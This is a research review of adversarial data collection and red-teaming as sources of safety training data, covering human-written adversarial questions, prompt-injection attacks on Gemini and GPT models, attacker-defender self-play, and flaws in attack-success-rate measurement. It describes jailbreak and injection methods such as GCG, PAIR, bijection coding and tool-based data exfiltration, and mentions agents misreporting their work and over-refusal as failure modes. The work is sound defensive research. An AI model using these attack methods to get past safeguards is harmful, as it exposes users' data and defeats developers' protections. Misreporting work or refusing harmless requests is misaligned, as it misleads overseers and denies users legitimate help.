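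Writing examples to fool a model is much like red-teaming, except that the tasks are ordinary ones, such as answering questions about a passage. Researchers can easily collect examples for the same task without using a model and compare the two sets as training data. Most of these experiments used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models from 2018 to 2020 that are tiny by current standards. Their scores are outdated, but the comparisons between training sets are still relevant to choosing attacks.

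### What the filter keeps

Suppose that a share p(t) of the questions people write are of type t, and the model fails on a share f(t) of that type. Among the questions that fool the model, the share of type t is

p(t) × f(t) / Σ p(s) × f(s)

where the sum runs over all types s. An invented example shows how much this can change the data:

| Type of question | Share of all questions | Model fails | Share of questions kept |
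|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and names | 60% | 5% | 18% |
| Reasons and comparisons | 37% | 30% | 65% |
| Wrong answer recorded | 3% | 95% | 17% |

The training set now contains few dates and names, though these may still be common when the model is used. It also contains many more wrong recorded answers, because a correct response from the model looks like a failure when the recorded answer is wrong.

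People also change what they write once they see what the model can do. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, counted the opening words in three sets of 1,130 questions about short passages:

| Opening word | Written without a model | Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | Written to fool BERT, successful |
|---|---|---|---|
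| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |

They think BERT was good at questions about dates and people, so writers who noticed this asked fewer such questions. That would explain the change from the ordinary questions to the random sample. The filter then removed about half of the remaining "when" questions.

Some of the weaknesses are specific to one trained copy of a model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions that BERT always got wrong, then retrained BERT on the same data with different random seeds. The new copies answered about 19% of those questions exactly right. Chang and colleagues found that jailbreaks similarly depend on the random seed. Bartolo and colleagues suggest having people write questions to fool several models at once, so that the data depends less on one model's quirks.

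### A randomized comparison

Kaushik and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether this filter produces better training data. They randomly assigned workers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions without a model. Each of the 741 people who took part read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions and highlighted the answers. Everyone earned the same base pay, but workers trying to fool a model could double it by succeeding with all five questions.

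The researchers then built training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions about each passage in every set. For example, if three of the five questions written to fool BERT about a passage had succeeded, one set received those three. Another received three chosen at random from the five, and another received three ordinary questions about the passage.

They trained three models on each set, ten times each, and tested them on three earlier adversarial collections and 12 outside datasets, which included biomedical, news and trivia questions. The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

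| Model trained | Training questions | 3 adversarial tests | 12 outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled BERT | 16.9% | 23.4% |
| BERT | Written to fool BERT, random | 19.5% | 30.2% |
| BERT | Ordinary | 17.7% | 33.2% |
| RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| RoBERTa | Written to fool BERT, random | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| ELECTRA | Fooled BERT | 20.6% | 29.5% |
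| ELECTRA | Written to fool BERT, random | 24.0% | 34.5% |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 20.6% | 35.9% |

All three models had their highest average scores on the outside tests when trained on ordinary questions. For BERT, the advantage of ordinary questions was statistically significant on nine of the 12 tests. On the adversarial tests, RoBERTa improved a lot after training on adversarial questions, while the other two models gained little or nothing from the adversarial questions that had successfully fooled a model.

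Training on adversarial data worked better on one outside test, DROP. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. DROP resembles the adversarial tests in that its creators also asked people to write questions that a model got wrong.

The most relevant comparison for red-teaming is between the successful questions and the random sample, since both came from people trying to fool the same model about the same passages. The random sample produced better results on all 12 outside tests with all three models. It also contained some successful questions, so comparing successes only with failures might show an even larger gap.

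This is good evidence that selecting examples because they fooled the model can lower their training value, but it doesn't show why. The successful questions covered a narrower range of topics, and they may also have contained more wrong answers, because Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

The damage was smaller when the models also trained on ordinary data. BERT scored an average of 9.8 points lower when trained on questions that had fooled a model than when trained on new ordinary questions. That gap fell to 6.1 points after Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set.

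### Stronger opponents and mixed training sets

Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions against three models of increasing strength: BiDAF, an older system, then BERT, then RoBERTa. They kept only the questions that fooled the model and trained on 10,000 from each collection. For comparison, they used 10,000 ordinary questions from SQuAD, a standard collection, about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's scores, from 0 to 100, for how closely the words of its answers matched the correct ones:

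| Test | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on questions that fooled BiDAF | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Natural Questions | 62.8 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| DROP | 39.4 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| Questions that fooled BiDAF | 53.8 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 57.1 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 34.0 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
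| Questions that fooled RoBERTa | 22.1 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 41.0 |

Training on each of the three adversarial sets greatly improved performance on adversarial tests. Adversarial data can also help on other tests, since training on the questions that fooled the weakest model, BiDAF, improved performance on Natural Questions, which was collected without a model in the loop.

However, questions that fooled a stronger model were generally worse training data. RoBERTa's score on SQuAD fell steadily as it was trained on questions that had fooled stronger models. Training on the questions that fooled BiDAF gave the best results on four of the six tests. Training on the questions that fooled the strongest model gave the best results only on the test made up of questions that had fooled RoBERTa.

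Some of the decline may come from bad questions. Bartolo and colleagues asked three other people to answer each test question. For 12% of the questions collected against BiDAF and 17% of those collected against RoBERTa, none of the three gave a matching answer. The researchers removed such questions from the test sets but not from the training sets. Some may have been valid but hard for people too.

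The order changed when they added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set of about 87,600 questions. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. Adding the questions that had fooled RoBERTa now gave the best results on all three adversarial tests. On the hardest test, RoBERTa scored 45.9 with those questions and 42.4 with the ones that had fooled BiDAF. Hard examples were therefore more useful once the model had plenty of ordinary ones, which fits the theory of Sorscher and colleagues.

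In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) also found that adversarial data worked well when mixed with other data. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote sentences to fool a model over three rounds, and each new round used a stronger model trained on data from the earlier ones. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed mistake was 18% in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

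To compare training sets of the same size, Nie and colleagues replaced about a sixth of 943,000 ordinary examples with their adversarial data. RoBERTa's accuracy on the adversarial examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for the first round, from 24.8% to 42.4% for the second, and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the third. Its accuracy on the ordinary tests changed by no more than 0.1 points. Training on the adversarial data alone gave 83.5% on one ordinary test, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary data, but the ordinary set was almost six times as large.

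Nie and colleagues' training set included examples that had failed to fool the model, so they could compare these with successful ones. The successful examples were much more valuable, the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues found. But other people had confirmed the labels of only the successful examples. The adversarial test sets also contained only successful examples, which probably favored training on the same kind.

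### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Writers who face the same model throughout can keep exploiting the same weakness. If researchers retrain the model on each round's examples, its weaknesses change and the writers have to look for new ones. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes 20 rounds of this process. The researchers used only ten passages so that the model would improve quickly, and the model only had to judge whether a sentence followed from its passage.

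In each round, one group wrote 550 sentences without a model, a second wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers updated after every round. At least three other workers labeled each sentence, and the researchers dropped sentences on which the labels didn't clearly agree. For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 varied examples about the same passages without a model.

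Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefit soon leveled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% for ordinary data. The model trained on the fixed opponent's data scored in between. The advantage carried over to ALBERT, a different model, which scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed opponent's data and 85.8% with the updated opponent's.

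On outside datasets, however, all three kinds of data gave similar results, and none clearly improved on the starting model. The gain was therefore limited to new questions about familiar passages. Several differences could explain why this experiment favored adversarial data and the one by Kaushik and colleagues did not:

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace, Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
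| Rounds of collection | 1 | 20 |
| Passages in the training data | About 3,400 | 10 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Examples kept | Successful ones, or a random sample | Successful and failed ones |
| Labels checked | About a fifth | All |
| Main test | Many outside datasets | New examples about the same passages |

With 700 examples per passage, writers may eventually cover most of the ways to ask about it, even if each round concentrates on a few weaknesses. Three questions per passage leave much larger gaps. Keeping the attempts that failed to fool the model also makes later training less likely to damage its performance on material it already handles well.

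Updating the model can't be the whole explanation, because data collected against a fixed model also worked better than ordinary data. Neither experiment varied the other differences one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most. But both are consistent with the idea that selecting examples that fool the model changes the distribution of the training data, and that the benefit depends on whether the test resembles the new distribution or the old one.

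A deployed chatbot receives both attacks and ordinary requests. New attacks resemble the adversarial tests because someone wrote them to succeed, though they may exploit different weaknesses. Ordinary requests resemble data written without a model in the loop. A developer who trains only on successful attacks could therefore make the model more resistant to similar attacks but worse at everything else, including recognizing harmless requests.

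### An early test on safety

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied human adversarial data collection to a safety problem. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. The researchers treated every injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

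The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. A language model then paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier also missed. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. About 11% of the final training set came from these attacks, and the rest was ordinary story text. The total stayed at 166,210 examples throughout, so the improvement can't come from having more data.

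| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The same without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The longer search times show that the classifier became harder to fool without blocking more harmless text. But both kinds of attack in the first two rows had also supplied training data, so their search times don't measure resistance to unfamiliar strategies. When members of the research team attacked the classifier using different heuristics, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. Even the contractors needed only about half an hour on average to fool the classifier.

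The original classifier missed only two injuries in the ordinary story text, too few for a reliable comparison with later classifiers. By a standard calculation for two independent samples, detecting a halving of that miss rate with 80% probability would take about 57,000 injuries per classifier. At the test set's injury rate of 2.4%, that means labeling more than two million examples per classifier. Ziegler and colleagues measured the attackers' search time partly because measuring rare failures by random sampling takes so many examples.

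The experiment also does not show which round supplied the best training data. Each round added its examples to those from earlier rounds, so any change reflects the value of adding those examples at that point in the sequence.

### Human attacks in 2025 and 2026

Red-teaming competitions still select human attacks by success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on the Gray Swan competition, describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks. After removing duplicates, the organizers took up to nine attacks for each combination of model and target behavior, which stops the easiest targets from dominating the benchmark. They also gave each participating company the complete attack data for its own models. The companies could repeat Kaushik and colleagues' comparison by training one copy of a model on successful attacks and another on a random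 sample of all attempts.

Prizes can also affect the data. In a competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the person with the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200. This probably encouraged short attacks, although a real attacker has no particular reason to be brief. The competition platform counted a human attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task, while automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's goal. The paper reported both sets of results using the easier standard, which makes the comparison fairer, but the human attackers had still been working toward the harder one.

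A developer may want red-teaming to change the distribution of the training data. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a system to intervene when an AI agent is about to do something unsafe. Red-teaming added 512 unsafe examples to the training data, mostly of failures that are rare in recorded agent runs. For instance, the share of cases in which an agent misreports its work rose 7.9-fold. Each new unsafe example has a closely matched harmless one, which should make the system less likely to treat everything unusual as dangerous.

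Recent comparisons of human and automated red-teamers mostly measure which breaks more models. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, which had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, on held-out human-written attacks from the Gray Swan competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This suggests that training on automated attacks can prepare a model for human ones. But people had written those attacks against older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also did not train a comparison model on an equal number of human attacks, so the result doesn't show which kind of attack is better for training.

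## Training against an attacker that keeps adapting

When a red team trains on stored attacks, it relies on success rates that it measured on an earlier version of the model. This suggests a good argument for using powerful attackers, since success may predict training value as long as the developer measures it on the current model. The developer would then keep a strong attacker running and retrain it as the defense improves.

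In this invented example, a red team has two attacks that use strategy X and one that uses strategy Y. The developer trains the model on the first attack and measures all three again:

| Attack | ASR before training | ASR after training on the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy X | 80% | 4% |
| Strategy X, reworded | 70% | 6% |
| Strategy Y | 30% | 28% |

A developer who followed the original ranking would train on the reworded attack next, although that could lower its success rate by at most 6 points. An attacker that is still learning would find that X no longer works and switch to Y. It would still choose attacks by how often they succeed, but it would be using up-to-date success rates.

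### How stored attacks go stale

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on automated attacks. Google's researchers first tested the trained model with 1,799 stored prompts containing injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. The injections had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5.

The researchers then had three attack programs build new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random text. The goal was to extract a passport number through an email or calendar tool:

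| Tool and attack program | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller improvement than on the stored prompts. TAP remained almost as successful against the calendar tool as before and needed only half as many queries. The stored prompts covered more tools and kinds of data, so the 18% and 42% are not strictly comparable. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training on attacks.

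Logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, allows a cleaner comparison. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) trained one model on ordinary data plus ten copies altered by PGD attacks on an earlier, frozen model, and another on PGD attacks generated against it as it learned. New attacks with a size limit of 0.1 succeeded 15.4% of the time on the first model and 0.8% on the second. With a limit of 0.2, the rates were 32.2% and 1.6%. The most damaging change to an input depends on the model's weights, so stored attacks become less relevant as training changes those weights.

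Old attacks can still be useful for testing defenses. Google's researchers tried the three attack programs against eight other defenses for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks built against the undefended model worked better than attacks built against the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defenses gave the attack programs poor feedback without removing the underlying weakness.

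### Moving the target

*Active Attacks* comes close to a controlled test of adaptation in language models. It compares two attackers that used the same training method and the same number of queries. The first faced a fixed target, while the second faced a target that periodically received safety training on the attacks found so far, which made those attacks less rewarding. After each update, the researchers also reset the second attacker to its original weights so that it would not keep returning to the same strategy.

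The researchers then used 1,024 prompts from each attacker to train defenses for four small models. In a test that included attacks from both attackers, defenses trained on the fixed-target attacker's prompts resisted 91.0% of attacks on average, compared with 99.7% for defenses trained on the moving-target attacker's prompts. The moving-target attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against defenses trained on the fixed-target attacker's prompts, while the fixed-target attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against defenses trained on the moving-target attacker's prompts. The moving-target attacker probably found many of the same weaknesses as the fixed-target attacker in its first round and others later.

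Using a moving target added only about 6% to the training time. The variety of the attacks grew with each round and leveled off after five. The final defenses learned from a stored collection of attacks from every round. In this experiment, adaptation helped by making that collection more varied, and the defender did not need a live attacker in its final training.

Keeping attacks from every round also protects against cycling. Suppose a defender learns to resist attack X, the attacker switches to Y, and the defender then trains only on Y. If the defender loses its resistance to X, the attacker can return to X, and the cycle can repeat without lasting progress. *CoER* (2026) and *CoDeL* (2026) also develop attackers and defenders together for prompt injection, and *CoER* uses a population of earlier models.

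### One model playing both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds to the rewritten version without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The defender earns a reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite reward, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

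They offer a theoretical reason for training both sides. In a simplified version of the game, the attacker tries to lower a safety score and the defender tries to raise it. A refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. The game is at equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt drew a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium therefore responds safely to every prompt.

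This argument favors powerful attackers, because the guarantee depends on the attacker being able to use any prompt that works. It also assumes accurate scoring and training that actually reaches the equilibrium. In practice, Liu, Jiang and colleagues reduced harmful answers without eliminating them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, and the harmless requests are ones that resemble jailbreaks:

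| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Self-play did much better on WildJailbreak in both comparisons. The first two kinds of training made the model much worse at following everyday instructions, so the last two rows are closer to what a company could use. In those rows, self-play did no better on DAN. Self-play also used about 50% more training examples than training on fixed attacks, and its attacks came from a different source, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

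Self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to sort the attacks by tactic into 35 categories. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used this approach on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. In each round, the training system chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text.

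After GPT-Red submits an attack, the defender continues its task with that attack in place. In prompt injection tasks, GPT-Red earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's work. If the defender resists but abandons the task, neither model earns a reward. The training system updates both models after each round.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore use many defenders with different weaknesses, which makes it harder for a single strategy to work on all of them. In one test, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models and found that attacks that had beaten one model did not always work on the other eight. All nine models were frozen, so the variety in attacks came from having different targets rather than from targets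 that adapted.

GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50%, with a best result of 89%, on tests that included the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, along with tasks and a whole field of work kept out of training. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

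These are large improvements, but GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.1 differ in more than their training on attacks. GPT-Red also trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. It could revise its drafts against GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues do not describe retraining it against that model before the test. A retrained version might succeed more often if the argument for adaptive attackers is right.

GPT-5.6 also seems to have learned from attacks that GPT-Red had already generated, as in the final stage of *Active Attacks*. The results therefore support using a trained attacker to collect examples, but they don't show that a production model needs a live attacker throughout its training. They also don't show whether the weaker half of the attacks was better training material than the stronger half, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model on the stronger half.

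### Patching a weakness after one example

A developer can also wait for new attacks to appear and respond quickly. In a 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, a fine-tuned classifier needed only one original example of each strategy to block most new attacks, including altered versions.

For each strategy, the researchers made 1,000 attempts to generate new variations. Generating more variations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them usually made less difference. This is a clear case of an attack's value falling after a repair, because the developer can generate many other examples from the first one, so a second example of the same strategy usually adds much less.

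The method requires the developer to notice a successful jailbreak, which Peng and colleagues assume is possible after the model has answered. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker could keep testing the patched classifier. Their results show how quickly a developer can fix a known weakness, but not how long an adaptive attacker would need to find another.

The repairs only slightly increased refusals of ordinary requests. The researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and they trained and tested it on requests from the same collection, which probably helped keep the increase small.

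### Separating strength, adaptation and variety

Training against an attacker that keeps learning may help because the attacker is stronger, because it responds to the current defense, or because it finds more kinds of attack. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change one factor while holding the others fixed.

Wallace and colleagues compared a self-play attacker with two frozen attackers, which did not learn during training, though one could still revise its attacks using the defender's responses. Self-play produced the fastest gains and the most robust defender against direct prompt injections. But the frozen attackers had no red-team training, so they were probably weaker as well as less adaptive. The comparison did not include an attacker trained to the same strength as the self-play attacker and then frozen.

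*Active Attacks* is better controlled because both attackers started from the same model and made the same number of queries. However, the moving-target attacker also restarted after every round and found more varied attacks. Making the same number of queries also doesn't guarantee that the attacks were equally strong. The experiment supports the procedure as a whole, but its main comparison can't show how much adaptation would help if the attacks were equally strong and varied.

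*Learning to Attack and Defend* holds adaptation roughly fixed and changes the attacker's strength. It trains Qwen2.5 7B against an attacker with either 7 or 14 billion parameters, with both sides learning in turn. The table also includes *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time:

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
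|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, smaller attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend*, larger attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |
| *Non-cooperative Games* | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |

Training against the larger attacker produced a safer model on WildJailbreak, which is evidence that stronger attackers help. It made almost no difference on DAN, where repeated runs of this method typically varied by about 6 points. The model also refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 4.4% for the model trained against the smaller attacker, so some of its extra safety may come from refusing more requests in general.

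Starting with an untrained attacker also led to weaker defenders on average, although results varied widely between runs. The researchers explain that the defender learns to block weak attacks before the attacker finds better ones. Almost every defense then succeeds, so group-relative rewards give the defender little to learn from. A strong attacker can therefore help early in joint training because it keeps producing attacks that sometimes work.

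The attacker in this experiment kept adapting but still showed mode collapse, settling on a narrow set of ways to present its requests. The researchers suggest this may explain the weaker results on DAN. Training both sides doesn't automatically produce varied attacks, although Liu, Jiang and colleagues found much more variety with self-play than with a fixed defender.

Variety can also help when the model under attack stays fixed. PIPETTE-Red, with its coverage reward, attacked only a frozen model. The full system that He and colleagues built kept the ASR of adaptive attackers against agents on AgentDojo between 0% and 10% across three models. Some of that protection came from PIPETTE-Blue, but a stored collection still worked well against attackers that kept revising their attacks.

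### Attackers from outside the training loop

A defender trained against one adaptive attacker may learn patterns specific to that attacker. Google's researchers used different tools and conversations for training and testing, but the same three attack programs for both. They acknowledge that they can't quantify the protection against unknown kinds of attack.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested their models against three attack methods not used in training. On Qwen2.5 14B, self-play cut the attack success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% for a method that rewrites single prompts and from 17.0% to 10.5% for one that optimizes them. A method that plans whole conversations still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Some protection carried over to unfamiliar attackers, but much less against long conversations. The baseline model had no extra safety training, so the test doesn't show whether a defender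 trained on fixed attacks would have done as well.

GPT-5.6's resistance to older human-written attacks is also evidence from outside the training loop. A harder test would be to let people, or an attacker trained by another method, attack the finished model repeatedly.

### Over-refusal during joint training

A defender can win against a very strong attacker by refusing almost everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested an existing method that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model went from answering 92.4% of harmless XSTest requests to answering 0.4%. Their own method avoided this collapse, probably because its rewards penalize unnecessary refusals.

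Over-refusal figures can also differ between evaluations of the same method. In the last table, the model trained with self-play answered 82.8% of the harmless XSTest requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report 96.0% for their self-play method on the same base model. This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods, and may come from different versions of the method or the test.

Other evidence on over-refusal is thinner. Wallace and colleagues say they measure it but give no figures for GPT-5.6. *Active Attacks* found that safety training barely changed scores on six tests of general ability, but those tests don't measure refusals. Some of the prompts it collected as attacks were simple yes-or-no questions about right and wrong, and a model trained to refuse them might also refuse people who ask such questions sincerely.

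## What red-team reports should measure

Red-team reports rely heavily on the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported it, 11 measured how varied the attacks were, and 3 measured utility. A developer looking for training data needs all three, and even the success rates are often hard to compare.

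### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the measurements must be accurate (measurement validity). They illustrate the first condition with medical trials, where no one would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate.

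They found a comparison of this kind in the jailbreak literature. On Llama 2 13B Chat, GCG, which adds a suffix to the request, had an ASR of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control the randomness of the answers, had an ASR of 89%. But GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and was scored only on the one that looked most harmful. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

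Repetition may also explain much of the success of more elaborate jailbreaks. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 jailbreaks on 160 requests, allowing about 50 attempts at each. The most successful jailbreak, LAA, had an ASR of 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same requests 50 times each without any jailbreak and reached 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate.

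The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

measured ASR = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and each attack.

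Some test requests are not harmful. One of the 160 is a request to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. These requests inflate the ASR, and they would also be bad training data, because a model trained to refuse them would learn to over-refuse.

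### How the judge can change the ranking

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by giving eight automated judges the same answers. They attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with GCG, using 520 harmful requests for each model, and one of the researchers labeled all 1,040 answers by hand. The table gives the ASR according to the human labels and the two judges that disagreed most about the models:

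| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A red team using the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama 3 was the more robust model, while one using OpenAI Moderation would conclude the opposite. The human labels show almost no difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly counted 34 of Llama 3's answers as successful attacks, and 32 of those answers seem to have been refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. A developer who used OpenAI Moderation to collect training data would therefore save failed attacks as successful ones.

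The two models were within a point of each other under the other six judges, and only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under all eight judges, a different attack, which suppresses refusals by altering the model's internal activity, beat GCG by between 58 and 91 percentage points. A large difference between attacks can therefore show up even with a poorly chosen judge, but a difference of a few points may not.

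Even with one judge, the ASR depends on the cutoff. When Wan and colleagues had a language model rate the answers from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only ratings of 5 did. Few papers explain such choices. Only 5 of the 76 developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the criterion, checking the judge against a small set of human labels, and reporting the judge's instructions, version and cutoff. Their own labels came from one person and concern two older models, so they treat the labels as a reference point rather than as the truth.

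Prompt injections are usually easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or made the payment that the attacker wanted.

### One attack with many settings

A jailbreak usually has settings, such as how many times the attacker may revise a request, and researchers often publish the ASR for only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call for distributional reporting, which means publishing the results for every combination tested. They summarize the results with two numbers. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

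VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 when all the variants work equally well and approaches 1 when the best variant far outperforms the average. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks.

They tested two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting the request, using role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority, for one to three rounds. That gives nine variants. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the model a code through examples and then makes the request in that code. Its 36 variants differ in how many letters the code changes and how many examples the attacker gives:

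| Attack | Model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The UC figures for PAIR combine the three approaches after three rounds. In every row, trying several variants broke at least 18 more requests than the best single variant.

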